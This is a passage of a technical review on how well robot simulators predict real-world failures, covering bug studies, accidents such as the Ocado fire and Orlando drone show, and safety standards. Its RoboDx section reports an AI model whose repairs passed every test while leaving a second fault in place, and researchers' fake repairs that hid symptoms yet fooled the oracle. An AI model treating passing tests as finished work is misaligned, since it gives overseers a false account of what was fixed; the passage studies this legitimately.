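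Some swarm researchers accept that their simulators are crude and try to make them underestimate how well the real robots will perform. *Simulate Less, Expect More* (2023) proposes simulated robots that are less capable than the real ones, in a harsher environment. If the simulated swarm still succeeds, the real one should too. *Discovery and Deployment of Emergent Robot Swarm Behaviors via Representation Learning* (2025) applies a related method to robots that cost about $80 each. The researchers measure the real robots, put the measurements into the simulator, and then exaggerate effects that a lightweight simulator cannot model exactly, such as collisions between robots.

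This produces fewer missed failures but more false alarms, which is usually preferable in a safety test. However, it is not always clear which change makes a robot more dangerous. At the warehouse crossing, slowing A when it goes first increases the danger because A spends longer in the shared square, while slowing B reduces the danger because B arrives later. Every vehicle in a fleet takes both roles at different times, so no single setting is pessimistic for all of them. Engineers would have to test several combinations, such as a slow A with a fast B.

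Paired tests of team failures are rarer still, apart from hand-picked cases such as Yeke and colleagues' drone demonstration. Chance also makes such tests hard to interpret, because a team's outcome often depends on message timing. Suppose a crossing scenario ends in a collision 30% of the time both on hardware and in a perfectly accurate simulator. If engineers run it once in each setting, the outcomes will differ with a probability of 2 × 0.3 × 0.7, or 42%, and only 30% of the simulated collisions will recur on hardware. The engineers might blame the simulator for differences caused by chance. To avoid this, they can run each scenario several times in both settings and compare the failure rates.

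Testers can also record the message delays and starting times of each physical run and feed them into the simulator. If the simulated vehicles then collide when the real ones did, the physics and the software are probably accurate enough for that scenario. A replay cannot show whether the simulator would have predicted the collision, because nobody would have known the delays beforehand. A useful set of paired tests would therefore include both replays and simulations run before the physical tests.

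### From Isaac Sim to a ROS 2 robot

Salimpour, Peña-Queralta and colleagues (2025), in *Sim-to-Real Transfer for Mobile Robots with Reinforcement Learning*, trained a navigation policy in Isaac Sim, tested it in Gazebo and then ran it as a ROS 2 program on a physical TurtleBot 4 Lite. The policy receives lidar distances, the direction and distance of the goal and its own latest speeds, and it returns the next driving and turning speeds. The researchers had trained it on simulated models of other robots and did not retrain it for the TurtleBot 4.

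The robot made ten attempts at each of four obstacle courses and succeeded in 10, 10, 8 and 7 of them. That is a good result for a policy transferred to a different robot, but Salimpour and colleagues did not run the same four courses in simulation, so we cannot tell whether Isaac Sim or Gazebo would have predicted the five failures. They report that the robot stayed at least 25 centimetres from obstacles in the successful trials, but the failed trials matter most for a safety test.

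People walking in front of the robot caused more difficulty. In Gazebo, the moving obstacle had been a box. The policy often struggled with sizes, speeds and directions that were absent from its training. After the first physical tests, the researchers changed the lidar sampling so that the robot could detect narrower moving obstacles. They suggest that safe movement around people may require an extra term in the training objective.

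The choice of simulator can greatly affect how well a policy works on hardware, even when the same system does the training. Li and colleagues describe HARBOR, a system in which AI agents set up the training of robot policies in several simulators and then test the policies on real robots. On four tasks with ten trials each, policies trained in Isaac Lab and two other simulators succeeded four to nine times per task, while those trained in a fourth, MJLab, succeeded at most twice. Most of the MJLab policies had also performed poorly in simulation, which indicated that they might fail on hardware.

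The table below lists this section's comparisons of simulation with hardware for which the number of runs, tasks or scenes is known. Only one covers robot teams, and it did not simulate them in Isaac Sim and has no pass-or-fail verdicts. Only one comparison in the table reports both missed failures and false alarms.

| Study | Robots | Simulator | Pairs | Missed failures | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
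| Sohail and colleagues | One rover | Gazebo | 60 disturbances, 120 comparisons | 28 of 59 simulated passes | 3 of 61 simulated failures |
| Nehme and colleagues, first simulator | One small robot at a time | MuJoCo | 15 designs that passed in simulation | 15 of 15 | Not measured |
| Nehme and colleagues, improved simulator | One small robot at a time | MuJoCo | 86 designs that passed in simulation | 29 of 86 | Not measured |
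| Agentic RSR, in Li and colleagues | One robot | Reconstructed scenes | 10 tasks solved in simulation | 2 of 10 | Unknown |
| ReSkill, in Li and colleagues | One robot | Reconstructed scenes | 80 trials in each setting, not matched | Unknown | Unknown |
| Zhu, Zhao and colleagues | One arm | MuJoCo | None: 92 simulated and 13 physical tasks | Unknown | Unknown |
| Gemini Robotics Team | One two-armed robot | Veo video model | 80 combinations of scene and instruction for comparing policies; a few safety scenes | Unknown | Unknown |
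| Salimpour and colleagues | One wheeled robot | Isaac Sim and Gazebo | None: 40 physical runs | Unknown | Unknown |
| Ligot and Birattari | Swarms of e-pucks | ARGoS | 1,385 runs | No pass-or-fail verdict | No pass-or-fail verdict |

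## Bugs and accidents of fielded robots that simulation might have caught

Engineers can start from a real failure, rather than from a scenario as in a paired test, and ask whether a simulated test would have produced it. This method cannot measure false alarms, but it has far more material to draw on, because software projects record the bugs they fix and investigators report on serious accidents.

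A simulated test can miss a real failure for three reasons: the simulator could not model it, nobody wrote a scenario that triggers it, or the test oracle did not count it as a failure. To catch the failure, a test has to succeed on all three counts:

chance of catching a failure = P(simulator can reproduce it) × P(a scenario triggers it) × P(oracle flags it)

Each probability is conditional on the earlier steps succeeding. If the simulator can reproduce 95% of failures, the scenarios trigger half of those, and the oracle flags half of the triggered failures, the tests catch about 24% of all failures. Most studies of recorded bugs estimate only whether a simulator could reproduce them, so their results are upper limits on the share that testing would have caught.

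### Early studies of recorded bugs

Sotiropoulos, Guiochet and colleagues (2017), in *Can Robot Navigation Bugs be Found in Simulation?*, studied the navigation software of Mana, an outdoor research robot. They read nearly 400 changes to the code, found 33 bug fixes, and judged whether each bug would appear in MORSE, a simulator based on a game engine. Their simulation was crude. It had no inertia at first, and it did not model slippery ground or the forces between the wheels and the ground.

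They ruled out only one bug, which depended on mechanical vibration while the robot turned on the spot. However, they actually reproduced only 11 of the 33. They judged the other 21 reproducible "in theory", for several reasons:

- Eleven were general programming errors, mostly memory leaks, which ordinary debugging tools can find.
- Four were in a function that no longer existed.
- Three involved a sensor that MORSE did not offer.
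- Three required an unrealistic configuration of the path planner.

Excluding general programming errors, the team reproduced half of the remaining 22 bugs. This supports the view that many navigation bugs can be reproduced without detailed physics, but citing "32 out of 33" would overstate the evidence.

The test oracle, which decides whether a run passes or fails, was a bigger problem than the physics. Because the existing test set-up detected only collisions, a test could have reproduced the bugs perfectly and still recorded a pass. The bugs made the robot spin endlessly, drive in circles until time ran out, or keep moving after it had detected an error.

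A larger study reached a similar conclusion about drones and other vehicles. Timperley, Afzal and colleagues, in *Crashing simulated planes is cheap* (2018), searched the history of the ArduPilot autopilot for changes described as fixes. Keyword filters cut 29,081 changes to 333, and two reviewers, with a third person to settle disagreements, kept 228. The team expected most of these bugs to be hard to reproduce in simulation. They found the opposite:

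| What the bug requires | Bugs, out of 228 |
|---|---|
| Specific physical hardware | 10 |
| Events happening at the same time | 13 |
| Particular surroundings, such as wind or a person | 22 |
| A particular configuration | 81 |

At least 183 bugs (80%) need no special hardware, simultaneous events or surroundings. This minimum assumes that no bug appears in more than one of the first three rows. One bug, caused by a single missing line of code, made a drone on the ground start a motor test when a user sent it the parachute command. A simple simulator can reproduce this, but only if someone sends that command while the simulated drone is on the ground.

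The researchers classified the bugs mostly by reading the code changes and ran the faulty software only in some cases, so the 80% is an estimate of how many bugs a simulator could reproduce, not of how many a test suite would find. They also built a prototype testing tool and showed how it could detect three of the bugs. More than a third of the bugs appear only in certain configurations, so a suite that always uses default settings would miss them.

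The figure may also be too optimistic for robot teams. Few of the ArduPilot bugs involved simultaneous events, but two vehicles meeting at a warehouse crossing routinely produce them. Only ten of the bugs appeared during emergency and recovery behaviour, which a team test deliberately triggers.

Waeselynck, Robert and colleagues later ran simulated tests of Oz, a commercial agricultural robot, and compared the results with the manufacturer's field tests. Despite crude physics, the simulation revealed most of the software problems found in the field, including the one that caused most of the failures. It also revealed a problem that the field tests had missed, which the manufacturer confirmed, according to *Software testing of stand-alone systems*, a summary by LAAS-CNRS, the French laboratory involved. But the simulation could also produce failures that would not occur in a real field. These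 results are stronger evidence than a judgement from reading code, but they come from one robot working alone.

### Bugs in ROS 2 systems

The bugs most relevant to a team in Isaac Sim are those in ROS 2 software. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Interaction Bugs in ROS-based Software*, looked at bugs that arise between components. From 1,402 closed bug reports in ten projects, including Nav2, they identified 364 such bugs and analysed a random third of them:

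| Where the interaction went wrong | Bugs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Between ROS programs | 83 | 69% |
| Between software and hardware | 18 | 15% |
| Between the robot and its surroundings | 20 | 17% |

The researchers did not test whether simulation could reproduce these bugs. Bugs in how ROS programs interact are good candidates for detection in simulation, because a test with Isaac Sim runs the same programs as the robot. In one example, Nav2's localisation program crashed because it deleted an old map while another part of the program was still using it to process a laser scan. To trigger the crash, the simulator only needs to supply a new map and a scan at almost the same moment. That timing may be rare, so one run without a crash would be weak evidence that the bug is absent.

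Seven of the 83 bugs involved the robots' namespace prefixes, and eight involved mismatched topic names. A simulated test can catch these only if it uses the real robots' start-up files. If the engineers write separate files for Isaac Sim, the test may miss a wrong prefix in the real robots' files.

Whether simulation catches a bug seen on hardware can also depend on how engineers connect the simulator. In one case, a steering controller treated position commands as speed commands. The error appears in simulation if the test runs that controller, but not if the ROS 2 bridge bypasses it and moves the simulated vehicle directly. The simulator can then seem unable to model the failure only because the engineers left out the faulty controller.

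In one of the 20 bugs involving the surroundings, Nav2's planner crashed when several moving obstacles approached the robot. The planner's code for clearing obstacles from the map could not handle a line that started and ended at the same point. A robot in a busy fleet often has several others approaching it, but a test with one robot and one moving box might never trigger the crash.

*RoboBugBench* (Tuzikov, 2026) ran real Nav2 bugs in Gazebo. To be included, a bug had to make the robot behave measurably differently over repeated runs from a robot with corrected software. Of the 38 bugs prepared, 33 met this condition. The other five did not, in some cases because the apparent difference came from the timing of the mission rather than the bug.

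That is a high share, but Tuzikov prepared only bugs that seemed suitable for such a test. More than half of the 33 concern settings that change while the robot is running. Despite dedicated searches, the collection has few or no bugs in collision checking for robots with complicated outlines, such as a forklift with its forks extended. The tests also measured only whether a known bug makes a difference when a mission is designed to trigger it, which is much easier than finding an unknown bug.

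Few developers write such missions in advance. Tuzikov notes that only 15 of 156 runtime bugs in an older collection, *ROBUST* (Timperley, van der Hoorn and colleagues, 2024), came with a test that exercised them. *ROBUST* recreates the faulty versions of seven ROS systems, for a total of 221 bugs. These systems used ROS 1, so the share of bugs with tests may differ for ROS 2.

### Faults that remain after a clean test

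Tuzikov also tested whether the oracle would accept fake repairs. For 11 of the bugs, the research team wrote a repair that hid the symptom without fixing the fault, and the oracle accepted all 11. A stricter statistical comparison of the same runs rejected four of the fake repairs and none of five genuine ones. An even stricter comparison rejected seven fake repairs, but also one genuine repair.

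No rule could detect some of the other fake repairs from the recorded data. In one, the localisation program accepted a new setting and reported success, but then ignored the setting. The robot moved the same way as with the genuine repair, and the log did not record which setting the program was using. To catch such a fault, engineers have to log the program's internal state as well as the robot's position, speed and collisions.

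A fault may also do no harm until something else goes wrong. Dan (2026), in *RoboDx*, calls this a quiet fault and gives the example of a simulated robot with two errors in its navigation software. One error made it steer back towards its route too weakly, and the other removed a limit that slowed it down in turns. The robot drove 21 test missions with each combination:

| Errors present | Missions failed, out of 21 |
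|---|---|
| Weak steering only | 6 |
| Missing speed limit only | 0 |
| Both | 16 |

The AI model Claude Opus 5.5 repaired the steering but left out the speed limit, and the robot then passed every mission. On 50 tasks with two faults each, the same model produced 49 repairs that passed all the tests, but only 17 of them removed both faults. Many of the remaining faults were wrong settings whose correct values were not in the documentation. Dan selected tasks in which the faults interact, so ordinary software probably contains a smaller share of quiet faults.

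A software error stays in the code until somebody removes it, whereas the earlier calculation about combinations treated faults as rare, independent events. If the code has no speed limit and the steering fails in one run out of 1,000, the dangerous combination occurs once in 1,000 runs rather than once in a million. Engineers therefore need to inject faults into software that has passed its normal tests, especially faults that should trigger speed limits, timeouts and emergency stops.

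### The Ocado warehouse fire

Accidents are harder to analyse than bugs because the public record rarely includes the software. In July 2021, a fire broke out at the online grocer Ocado's warehouse in Erith, south-east London, where robots drive on a raised grid and lift crates of groceries from the stacks below. Ocado said that a collision between three robots on the grid had caused the fire, but its statement did not explain why they collided.

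A simulator could represent three robots on a grid, and any reasonable test oracle would flag a collision between them. Whether a test would have produced this collision depends on what caused it. A late message, a worn wheel and an error in the traffic software would each require a different scenario, and the simulator might not model wheel wear.

Robot simulators such as Isaac Sim do not calculate how a battery or cable damaged in a collision ignites, or how flames spread through plastic crates. Engineers can still account for fire by treating any collision above a certain force as a possible fire and testing what the other robots do next, such as whether they clear the area and leave a route for firefighters. Ocado had reason to consider this scenario because a fire that started at a robot charging point had destroyed its Andover warehouse in 2019.

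### The Orlando drone show

On 21 December 2024, several drones collided and fell during a holiday show with hundreds of drones at Lake Eola in Orlando, Florida. One hit and seriously injured a seven-year-old boy. According to the U.S. National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, the show's position had shifted from the plan, and a file with launch settings had not properly reached the drones. These preparation errors misaligned the flight paths and brought the drones closer to the audience.

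A simulator can represent nearly all of this. Rotating a show by seven degrees moves a drone 100 metres from the centre of rotation by about 12 metres, which simple geometry can predict. A tester can also withhold a settings file from some of the drones and see whether their paths cross. The fall itself needs only basic physics. Without air resistance, a drone that loses power at height h while flying at speed v lands at a horizontal distance of

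v × √(2h/g)

Ignoring air resistance, a drone that falls from 100 metres while moving horizontally at 5 metres per second lands about 23 metres away. An audience 30 metres from the planned flight path would be beyond that distance, but if the path moved 12 metres closer, the drone could hit people.

This scenario is hard to think of because designers naturally simulate a show with the correct files and position to check whether the planned paths are safe. Mistakes made on site happen after that check. To include them, testers would have to treat the crew's preparations as part of the system and inject errors into them, for example by loading an old file or starting with the wrong heading.

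The oracle would also need an extra rule, because a check for collisions between drones would catch part of the failure but not the drones moving closer to the audience. The oracle could calculate at every moment where each drone would land if it lost power, and fail the run if that point was among the spectators.

### Waymo cars in a power cut and a road closure

Driverless cars are robot teams in the sense that they share roads, software and remote staff. In December 2025, a large power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights, and many of Waymo's cars stopped at junctions and blocked traffic. Waymo later said that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes send a request to remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go. So many cars sent requests at once that the replies were delayed.

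A test of one car at one dark traffic light would probably have passed, since the car would request help and quickly get an answer. The failure appears only when enough cars need help at the same time. Suppose remote staff can answer 40 requests a minute and each car drives for 10 minutes between requests. With 200 cars, the staff could answer each car every 5 minutes, so there is little waiting. With 800 cars, each car gets an answer only every 20 minutes, so it drives for 10 minutes and then stands still for about 10.

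A short program that models the cars as a queue would show the problem, and photorealistic images of junctions would add nothing. Dark traffic lights are an obvious thing to test, but it is less obvious to switch off the lights across a whole city and include the remote staff in the simulation. If the test counted only collisions, the cars would still have passed, because they were standing still.

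In November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no injuries or collisions, according to *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (Fortune, November 2026). Waymo paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year.

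A driving simulator can represent cones, signs and stationary patrol cars. Engineers would probably include some road closures because they are common, but would be less likely to include police cars deliberately holding back traffic. The test would also need an oracle that counts entry into a closed road as a violation even when a car hits nothing. The oracle needs its own record of the closure, because if it relies on the same out-of-date map as the cars, it will classify the road as open.

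The four incidents differ in where a simulated test would most likely have gone wrong:

| Incident | Could a simulator represent it? | Would testers have thought of it? | Would a collision-only oracle flag it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ocado fire, 2021 | The collision, but not the fire | Unclear, because the cause of the collision is not public | Yes |
| Orlando drone show, 2024 | Yes | Perhaps not, because the errors came during preparation on site | Only the collisions between drones |
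| San Francisco power cut, 2025 | Yes, even with a simple model | One dark traffic light, probably; a whole city, less likely | No |
| Freeway closure, 2026 | Yes | A closure, probably; police holding back traffic, less likely | No |

More accurate simulated physics would have helped little with the last three incidents. The main obstacles to catching them in simulation were the choice of scenarios and the rules for what counts as a failure, as with many of the recorded bugs. But four prominent incidents cannot show how common each reason is.

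### Why the records give a distorted picture

The best-known incidents overrepresent failures in public places and failures with severe results, because accidents reach the news when they injure somebody, start a fire or block city streets. A near collision between two warehouse vehicles is recorded at most in a company's log. The best-known incidents may also overrepresent unusual causes, because companies tend to fix common ones early.

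Bug records have gaps too. *A study on software bugs in unmanned aircraft systems* examined reported bugs in ArduPilot and PX4, then simulated sensor bugs to study their effects. The simulations showed that the projects' records understated the frequency and severity of these bugs. Mishandled sensor readings were also the leading cause of crashes due to bugs. Timperley and colleagues' collection could over-represent simple bugs, since those are easier to report and repair. The researchers often could not tell whether developers had found a bug in the field or in simulation. Bugs found in simulation are by definition reproducible there, so they would raise the share of bugs that appears reproducible in simulation.

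Accident records can make simulation look less useful than it is, because they leave out the failures it prevented. Suppose a fleet's software contains 100 bugs that could cause an accident, and simulated tests catch 80 of them before release. Investigators later see only accidents from the other 20 and might conclude that simulation is useless. They would see the same accidents if the software had contained only those 20 bugs and the tests had caught none.

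Accident scenarios look more obvious in hindsight than they were beforehand. Timperley and colleagues mention the ExoMars lander, which crashed on Mars in October 2016 at a cost of about $350 million. When investigators recreated the circumstances in simulation, the simulated lander crashed too, but they already knew which circumstances to enter. Before the landing, engineers would have had to pick them out of a vast number of possibilities. Hodge and colleagues describe how the road-vehicle standard ISO 21448 deals with this by separating known dangerous scenarios from unknown ones. After an accident, its scenario moves from the unknown group to the known group.

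After a field failure, engineers can avoid much of this hindsight by testing the software version that failed with the scenarios and oracle they had before the failure. If the suite misses the failure, they add the scenario and run it again. If the oracle now reports the violation, the suite lacked only the scenario. If the violation occurs but the oracle records a pass, the oracle needs another rule. If the violation does not occur, the simulator may lack something essential. Over several years, a company could learn how often each of these three reasons applies to its fleet.

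Researchers could run a similar test across many systems using public bug collections. ROBUST provides the faulty versions of its 221 bugs, and Robo-SWE, a newer collection from Li and colleagues, has 236 repair tasks from 28 robotics projects, some of them ROS 2 systems. Researchers could give testers the faulty software without the bug reports, let them write scenarios and oracles for a fixed number of hours, and count how many of the bugs they find. This would give an estimate of all three probabilities together, which researchers cannot get from reading old bug fixes.

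## What test engineers report and what safety standards accept

ANYbotics, a company in Zurich, has given a detailed account of what simulated tests did for its engineers before a release. Its four-legged robot, ANYmal, inspects industrial plants for leaks, corrosion and faulty equipment. *Bridging Research and Practice in Simulation-based Testing of Industrial Robot Navigation Systems* (Khatiri, Viña Barrientos and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company adopted Surrealist, a program that searches for obstacle layouts a robot cannot handle. The tests ran in Gazebo with fixed obstacles and one robot rather than a team.

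### Automated tests at ANYbotics

The trial began with a three-month pilot on two experimental navigation algorithms, A and B. The robot had to walk 10 metres past boxes, past cylinders or through a corridor. Surrealist started from five hand-made layouts and moved, resized and turned the obstacles. It ran each new layout and favoured changes that brought the robot closer to an obstacle. A run succeeded if the robot reached its goal in time without hitting anything. A separate protection layer stopped the robot whenever it predicted a collision.

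| Algorithm tested | Algorithm the search targeted | Tests | Reached the goal | Safety stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 429 | 40.3% | 42.2% |
| B | A | 429 | 71.2% | 7.7% |
| B | B | 422 | 68.3% | 11.1% |

Algorithm A performed poorly at gaps narrower than 1.5 metres. Sometimes it entered the gap and triggered a safety stop, and sometimes it did not enter a gap that was wide enough and ran out of time. The second row overstates B's advantage, because the search had tuned those tests to A's weaknesses. The third row is a fairer comparison, and B still did much better than A. These figures are not failure rates for a real plant, because the search looked for difficult layouts.

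B's advantage came entirely from fewer safety stops. Runs that ended in neither success nor a safety stop made up 17.5% of A's total and about 21% of B's. A lone robot that gives up in a corridor only loses time, but in a team it could block the others.

After the pilot, a senior engineer who had not taken part in it led the use of Surrealist for six months. The engineers generated tests against the current release of ANYmal's navigation software, then ran the same tests on four candidates for the next release. ANYbotics keeps those results confidential. During field tests of the current release, the engineers found two new types of failure and asked Khatiri to generate simulated tests to help diagnose them.

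Eight engineers then watched a 14-minute video about the project and filled in a questionnaire. Five rated Surrealist effective at finding previously unknown failures, and three rated it very effective. Half found its scenarios harder than the ones they usually wrote by hand. Three rated the effort of turning a real incident into a simulated scenario as high, and one suggestion was to build scenarios automatically from the robot's recorded sensor data. One engineer would not release new navigation software without testing it in Surrealist, while another would still retest on the real robot.

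### What eight ratings can show

All eight engineers worked for the company in the trial, as did two of the paper's five authors. Only three of the engineers had used the tool themselves, and the other five knew it from presentations and discussions. Even if the eight were a random sample of a larger group, their unanimous approval would show with 95% confidence only that at least 69% of the group would approve. The share of the group who would find the scenarios harder, as half of the eight did, could be anywhere from 16% to 84%.

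The ratings also do not measure how well simulation predicted physical failures. Khatiri and colleagues do not report how many simulated failures the engineers reproduced on ANYmal, so precision and recall are unknown. One engineer wrote, "I never saw a failure case that we did not yet see with Surrealist". This is hard to reconcile with the two new types of failure found in the field tests, unless the engineer was counting the simulated tests that followed.

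The questionnaire is better evidence of how engineers use such a tool. All eight chose regression testing (rerunning old tests on new software) as a valuable use. Most of those who answered also found Surrealist very valuable for deciding which physical tests to run first. Their concerns about realism included the lack of sensor noise, moving obstacles and irregular shapes. Moving obstacles matter especially for a fleet, because every robot is a moving obstacle to the others.

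Adapting the tools took one researcher three months at about 80% of their time, although the new classes had only about 600 lines of code. ANYbotics already had a detailed simulation of its robot, and a company without one would need longer.

### What other engineers report

*Simulation for Robotics Test Automation*, by Afzal, Katz and colleagues, reports a November 2019 survey of 82 robotics developers. Of these, 84% had used simulation for testing, but physical field testing was still the main way of checking robots. *A Study on the Challenges of Using Robotics Simulators for Testing* (Afzal, Katz and colleagues, 2020), an earlier paper on the same survey, reports that 42 developers had tried to automate simulated tests and 33 of those had run into difficulties. Twenty-eight had at some point decided against simulation for a project. Fifteen of them said it was not realistic enough and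 15 said they lacked time or resources, and they could give more than one reason.

Some of the complaints are now less pressing. Developers in 2019 struggled to control simulators by script, but Isaac Sim now supports a standard set of requests for doing so. Other complaints still apply to robot teams. One developer called combining a wireless network simulation with a terrain simulation "a classic problem", and engineers who test a fleet in Isaac Sim still have to connect a network simulator themselves.

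We can infer little about how thoroughly a company tests in simulation from the fact that it does so. *Beyond the Control Equations*, a 2026 study of robot control software, looked for evidence of testing in the developers' code. It counted even a file for starting a simulator as evidence of simulated testing, because such testing is often improvised and manual.

Engineers who test self-driving cars have more experience deciding when simulated evidence is sufficient. Song, Gao and colleagues interviewed nine experts from nine companies in six countries for *In the Driver's Seat* (2026). The experts' companies use simulation for large numbers of scenarios and for dangerous situations, but still rely on physical tests where hardware, communication delays or sensor effects matter. The experts judged a simulator by its purpose, so one good enough for testing route planning may be unsuitable for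 testing cameras.

One expert warned that a neural network may behave differently after engineers compress it to run on the vehicle's computer. Robot developers can have the same problem if they test the original network on a powerful workstation and install a smaller version on the robot. Another expert described critical failures that occur only occasionally, are hard to reproduce and had no general solution.

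The interviewees also had no generally effective way to decide when a vehicle is safe enough. They combined test results, regulations, distance driven and engineering judgement. Nine interviewees are too few to represent the industry, and the researchers recruited seven of them through existing contacts.

Research does not seem to concentrate on that decision. Practitioners at one self-driving company listed 12 open questions. The two they ranked highest were how to test systems that a single neural network largely controls and how to know when testing is complete. *From Research to Practice* (2026) matched these two questions with 17 relevant papers. Sixteen were about generating critical scenarios, and only one helped argue that testing was complete.

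### What a credibility assessment contains

A credibility assessment is a documented argument that a simulation is accurate enough for a stated use. It lets an assessor who did not build the simulation check what the engineers claim for it. For the warehouse crossing, where vehicle A decides whether to pass ahead of vehicle B, it might contain the following:

| Part | Example for the crossing |
|---|---|
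| Intended use | Predict whether two rigid vehicles collide on dry concrete at up to 1.5 metres per second, with messages up to one second late. Do not use it to predict contact force. |
| Validation data | Recordings of hard stops, turns and message delays from the real building, none of them used to fit the simulator |
| Error bounds | The largest accepted differences in stopping distance, position and message delay |
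| Version control | The exact versions of Isaac Sim, the physics engine, the scene file and the robot software, with the settings of each |

Stating the intended use helps prevent engineers from applying a good result too widely, for example to a wet loading dock. Recording the versions also matters because a simulator upgrade or a change to the scene file can invalidate the comparison with hardware.

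NASA's modelling standard, NASA-STD-7009B, covers data traceability, verification, validation, technical review and process management. Verification checks whether the program solves its equations correctly, while validation checks whether the results match the physical world. *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* (Barbedienne, Lanugue and colleagues, 2026) notes that engineers have to review the requirements with every modification, and describes the standard as best suited to simulations where an error would have serious consequences.

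Rules for automated vehicles are the closest precedent for mobile robots. The UN's guidelines on testing automated driving, known as NATM, recommend comparing virtual and physical tests. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026) reports that, under these guidelines, developers should also justify any conclusion that goes beyond the scenarios they compared. Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars, checks the simulation model and runs physical tests. The European Union's rules for approving driverless vehicles also include a credibility assessment, but Barbedienne and colleagues describe the rules as general and qualitative.

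SACE is an eight-stage method for assuring the safety of autonomous systems in complex environments. According to Hodge and colleagues, scenarios help to identify dangerous interactions in stage 2, test the limits of safe operation in stage 7 and verify the system's behaviour in stage 8. SACE encourages simulation but gives little guidance on how to do it. PAS 8800, a specification for AI in road vehicles, requires artificial edge cases but does not prescribe how to produce or check them.

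Barbedienne and colleagues criticise the assessment frameworks they reviewed for relying largely on what developers report about their own models. An assessor may therefore see a well-organised file but be unable to check the measurements. The frameworks also assess models individually, whereas a test of a robot team combines models of vehicles, sensors, people and a network. The combined error can be too large even when each model is within its accepted error.

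Suppose the crossing assessment allows errors of up to 8 centimetres in A's stopping distance, 5 centimetres in each vehicle's position and 0.1 seconds in message delay. B travels 15 centimetres in 0.1 seconds, so the errors could add up to 33 centimetres. If the vehicles miss each other by 25 centimetres in simulation, the engineers cannot rule out a collision on the real floor, even though every model met its limit. Adding the errors can also understate the problem in a fleet, because a small delay may change which vehicle goes first and, with it, the paths of all the others.

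Sensitivity analysis helps engineers find the errors that matter most. In the Morris method, which Barbedienne and colleagues recommend as a cheap first step, engineers start from a random combination of settings, change one setting at a time and measure

effect = change in smallest distance between vehicles / change in the setting

They repeat this from several starting combinations. A setting matters if its average effect, ignoring sign, is large. If the effect varies widely, it probably depends on other settings. With p settings and k starting combinations, the method takes k(p + 1) runs, so 12 settings and 10 combinations take 130 runs. At three and a half minutes each, the runs take under eight hours on one computer. The engineers can then spend most of their hardware time measuring the few settings that matter most. The method cannot show whether anything missing from the simulator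 matters.

### Physical tests in robot standards and law

ISO 3691-4, the international standard for driverless industrial trucks, covers most warehouse vehicles. It sets out safety requirements and ways to verify them, including physical tests in which the truck must detect cylinders that represent parts of a person and stop. One cylinder, roughly the size of a lower leg, stands upright and is 7 centimetres across and 40 centimetres high. The other lies on the floor and is 20 centimetres across and 60 centimetres long.

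These tests check the real sensor, brakes and floor contact together, which Isaac Sim cannot do. But the cylinders do not move, so a truck could pass the tests and still hit somebody who walks towards it. The standard applies to trucks and their systems, which can include the software that directs several trucks. But its detection tests involve only one truck at a time, so passing them does not show that two trucks will cross safely when a message is late.

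ISO 10218, revised in 2025, covers industrial robots in one part and complete robot installations in the other. Engineers can verify some of its requirements from drawings and documents, but need practical tests or measurements for others. The revision incorporated the contact limits for robots that work beside people, which engineers check by measuring force and pressure on the finished installation. An installation can contain several robot arms, but the standard does not focus on fleets of mobile vehicles.

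*ROBOGATE* (2026) notes that ISO 10218 and its companion on collaborative robots, ISO/TS 15066, give limited guidance on validating policies that a robot has learned. It adds that robotics has no established equivalent of the automatic pass-or-fail check that many software companies run before a release. A company could set its own rule, such as blocking any version that fails any of the 1,100 crossing scenarios. Passing would show only that the new version did not bring back a known failure in simulation.

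The EU Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027. It sets general safety requirements rather than a fixed list of physical tests, and requires manufacturers to assess the risks, carry out the necessary tests and document the results. Manufacturers can use recognised European standards to show that they comply. If a machine-learning system with self-evolving behaviour performs a safety function, an outside body must take part in the assessment.

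The regulation addresses fleets only indirectly, through its rules for groups of machines that work together as a whole. The stop controls for such a group must be able to stop related equipment if its continued movement would be dangerous. A fleet under one traffic controller plausibly fits this description, but vehicles from several companies that only share a floor are harder to classify. Simulation can help show which vehicles need to stop, but engineers would still have to measure on the real floor how quickly the stop command reaches those vehicles and how far they travel before stopping.

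### NVIDIA's Halos for Robotics

In June 2026, NVIDIA (2026) announced Halos for Robotics, a collection of safety hardware, software and inspection services. It includes a robot computer with separate safety circuits, an operating system for safety functions and designs for safety applications. Agility was the first company to adopt Halos and is using parts of it to help its humanoid robot Digit detect people. When Halos was announced, the operating system and the first application design were in early access.

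That design, the Outside-In Safety Blueprint, uses cameras mounted around a workplace to extend what a robot can detect. NVIDIA gives the example of a forklift loading a trailer. The forklift's own safety sensors may register the trailer walls as obstacles and stop it repeatedly. If the cameras show that nobody is in the loading area, the system switches off the forklift's own protection while it works inside the trailer. When a worker enters the area, the system switches the protection back on.

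Isaac Sim can generate artificial camera images for testing this system. One important test would delay the message that a worker has entered the area. According to NVIDIA, the software discards messages that arrive too late, so it always acts on recent information. Testers should check that a discarded warning does not leave the forklift's protection switched off. NVIDIA describes a separate monitor that detects lost connections and poor camera images, and the test should include delays too short to trigger it. A physical test would then have to measure the time from the worker's first step into the area until the forklift stops.

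TÜV Rheinland, a testing and certification company, inspected the safety concept for the trailer example, which is different from certifying a particular forklift in a particular warehouse. NVIDIA states that the robotics middleware and some development tools in Halos are "not yet for safety applications". A company that coordinates its fleet through middleware therefore needs its own evidence that late or lost messages cannot cause harm.

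NVIDIA has a commercial interest in assessors accepting simulated evidence. It makes Isaac Sim, sells the computers that run it and supplies the robot's safety hardware. Isaac Sim is open source, but wider use of it can increase sales of NVIDIA's hardware. The company also runs the Halos AI Systems Inspection Lab, which checks whether customers have integrated the Halos parts correctly.

The American accreditation body ANAB has accredited the lab, and an outside agency such as TÜV Rheinland or UL Solutions issues the final certificate. However, NVIDIA promotes the arrangement partly because customers don't need to have the whole platform reassessed, so the outside agency may rely on the lab's earlier work. NVIDIA's description of Halos gives no figure for how often Isaac Sim's safety results matched physical tests. An assessor should ask for that comparison on the customer's own robots, including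 scenarios that passed in simulation.

### How much of the evidence simulation should provide

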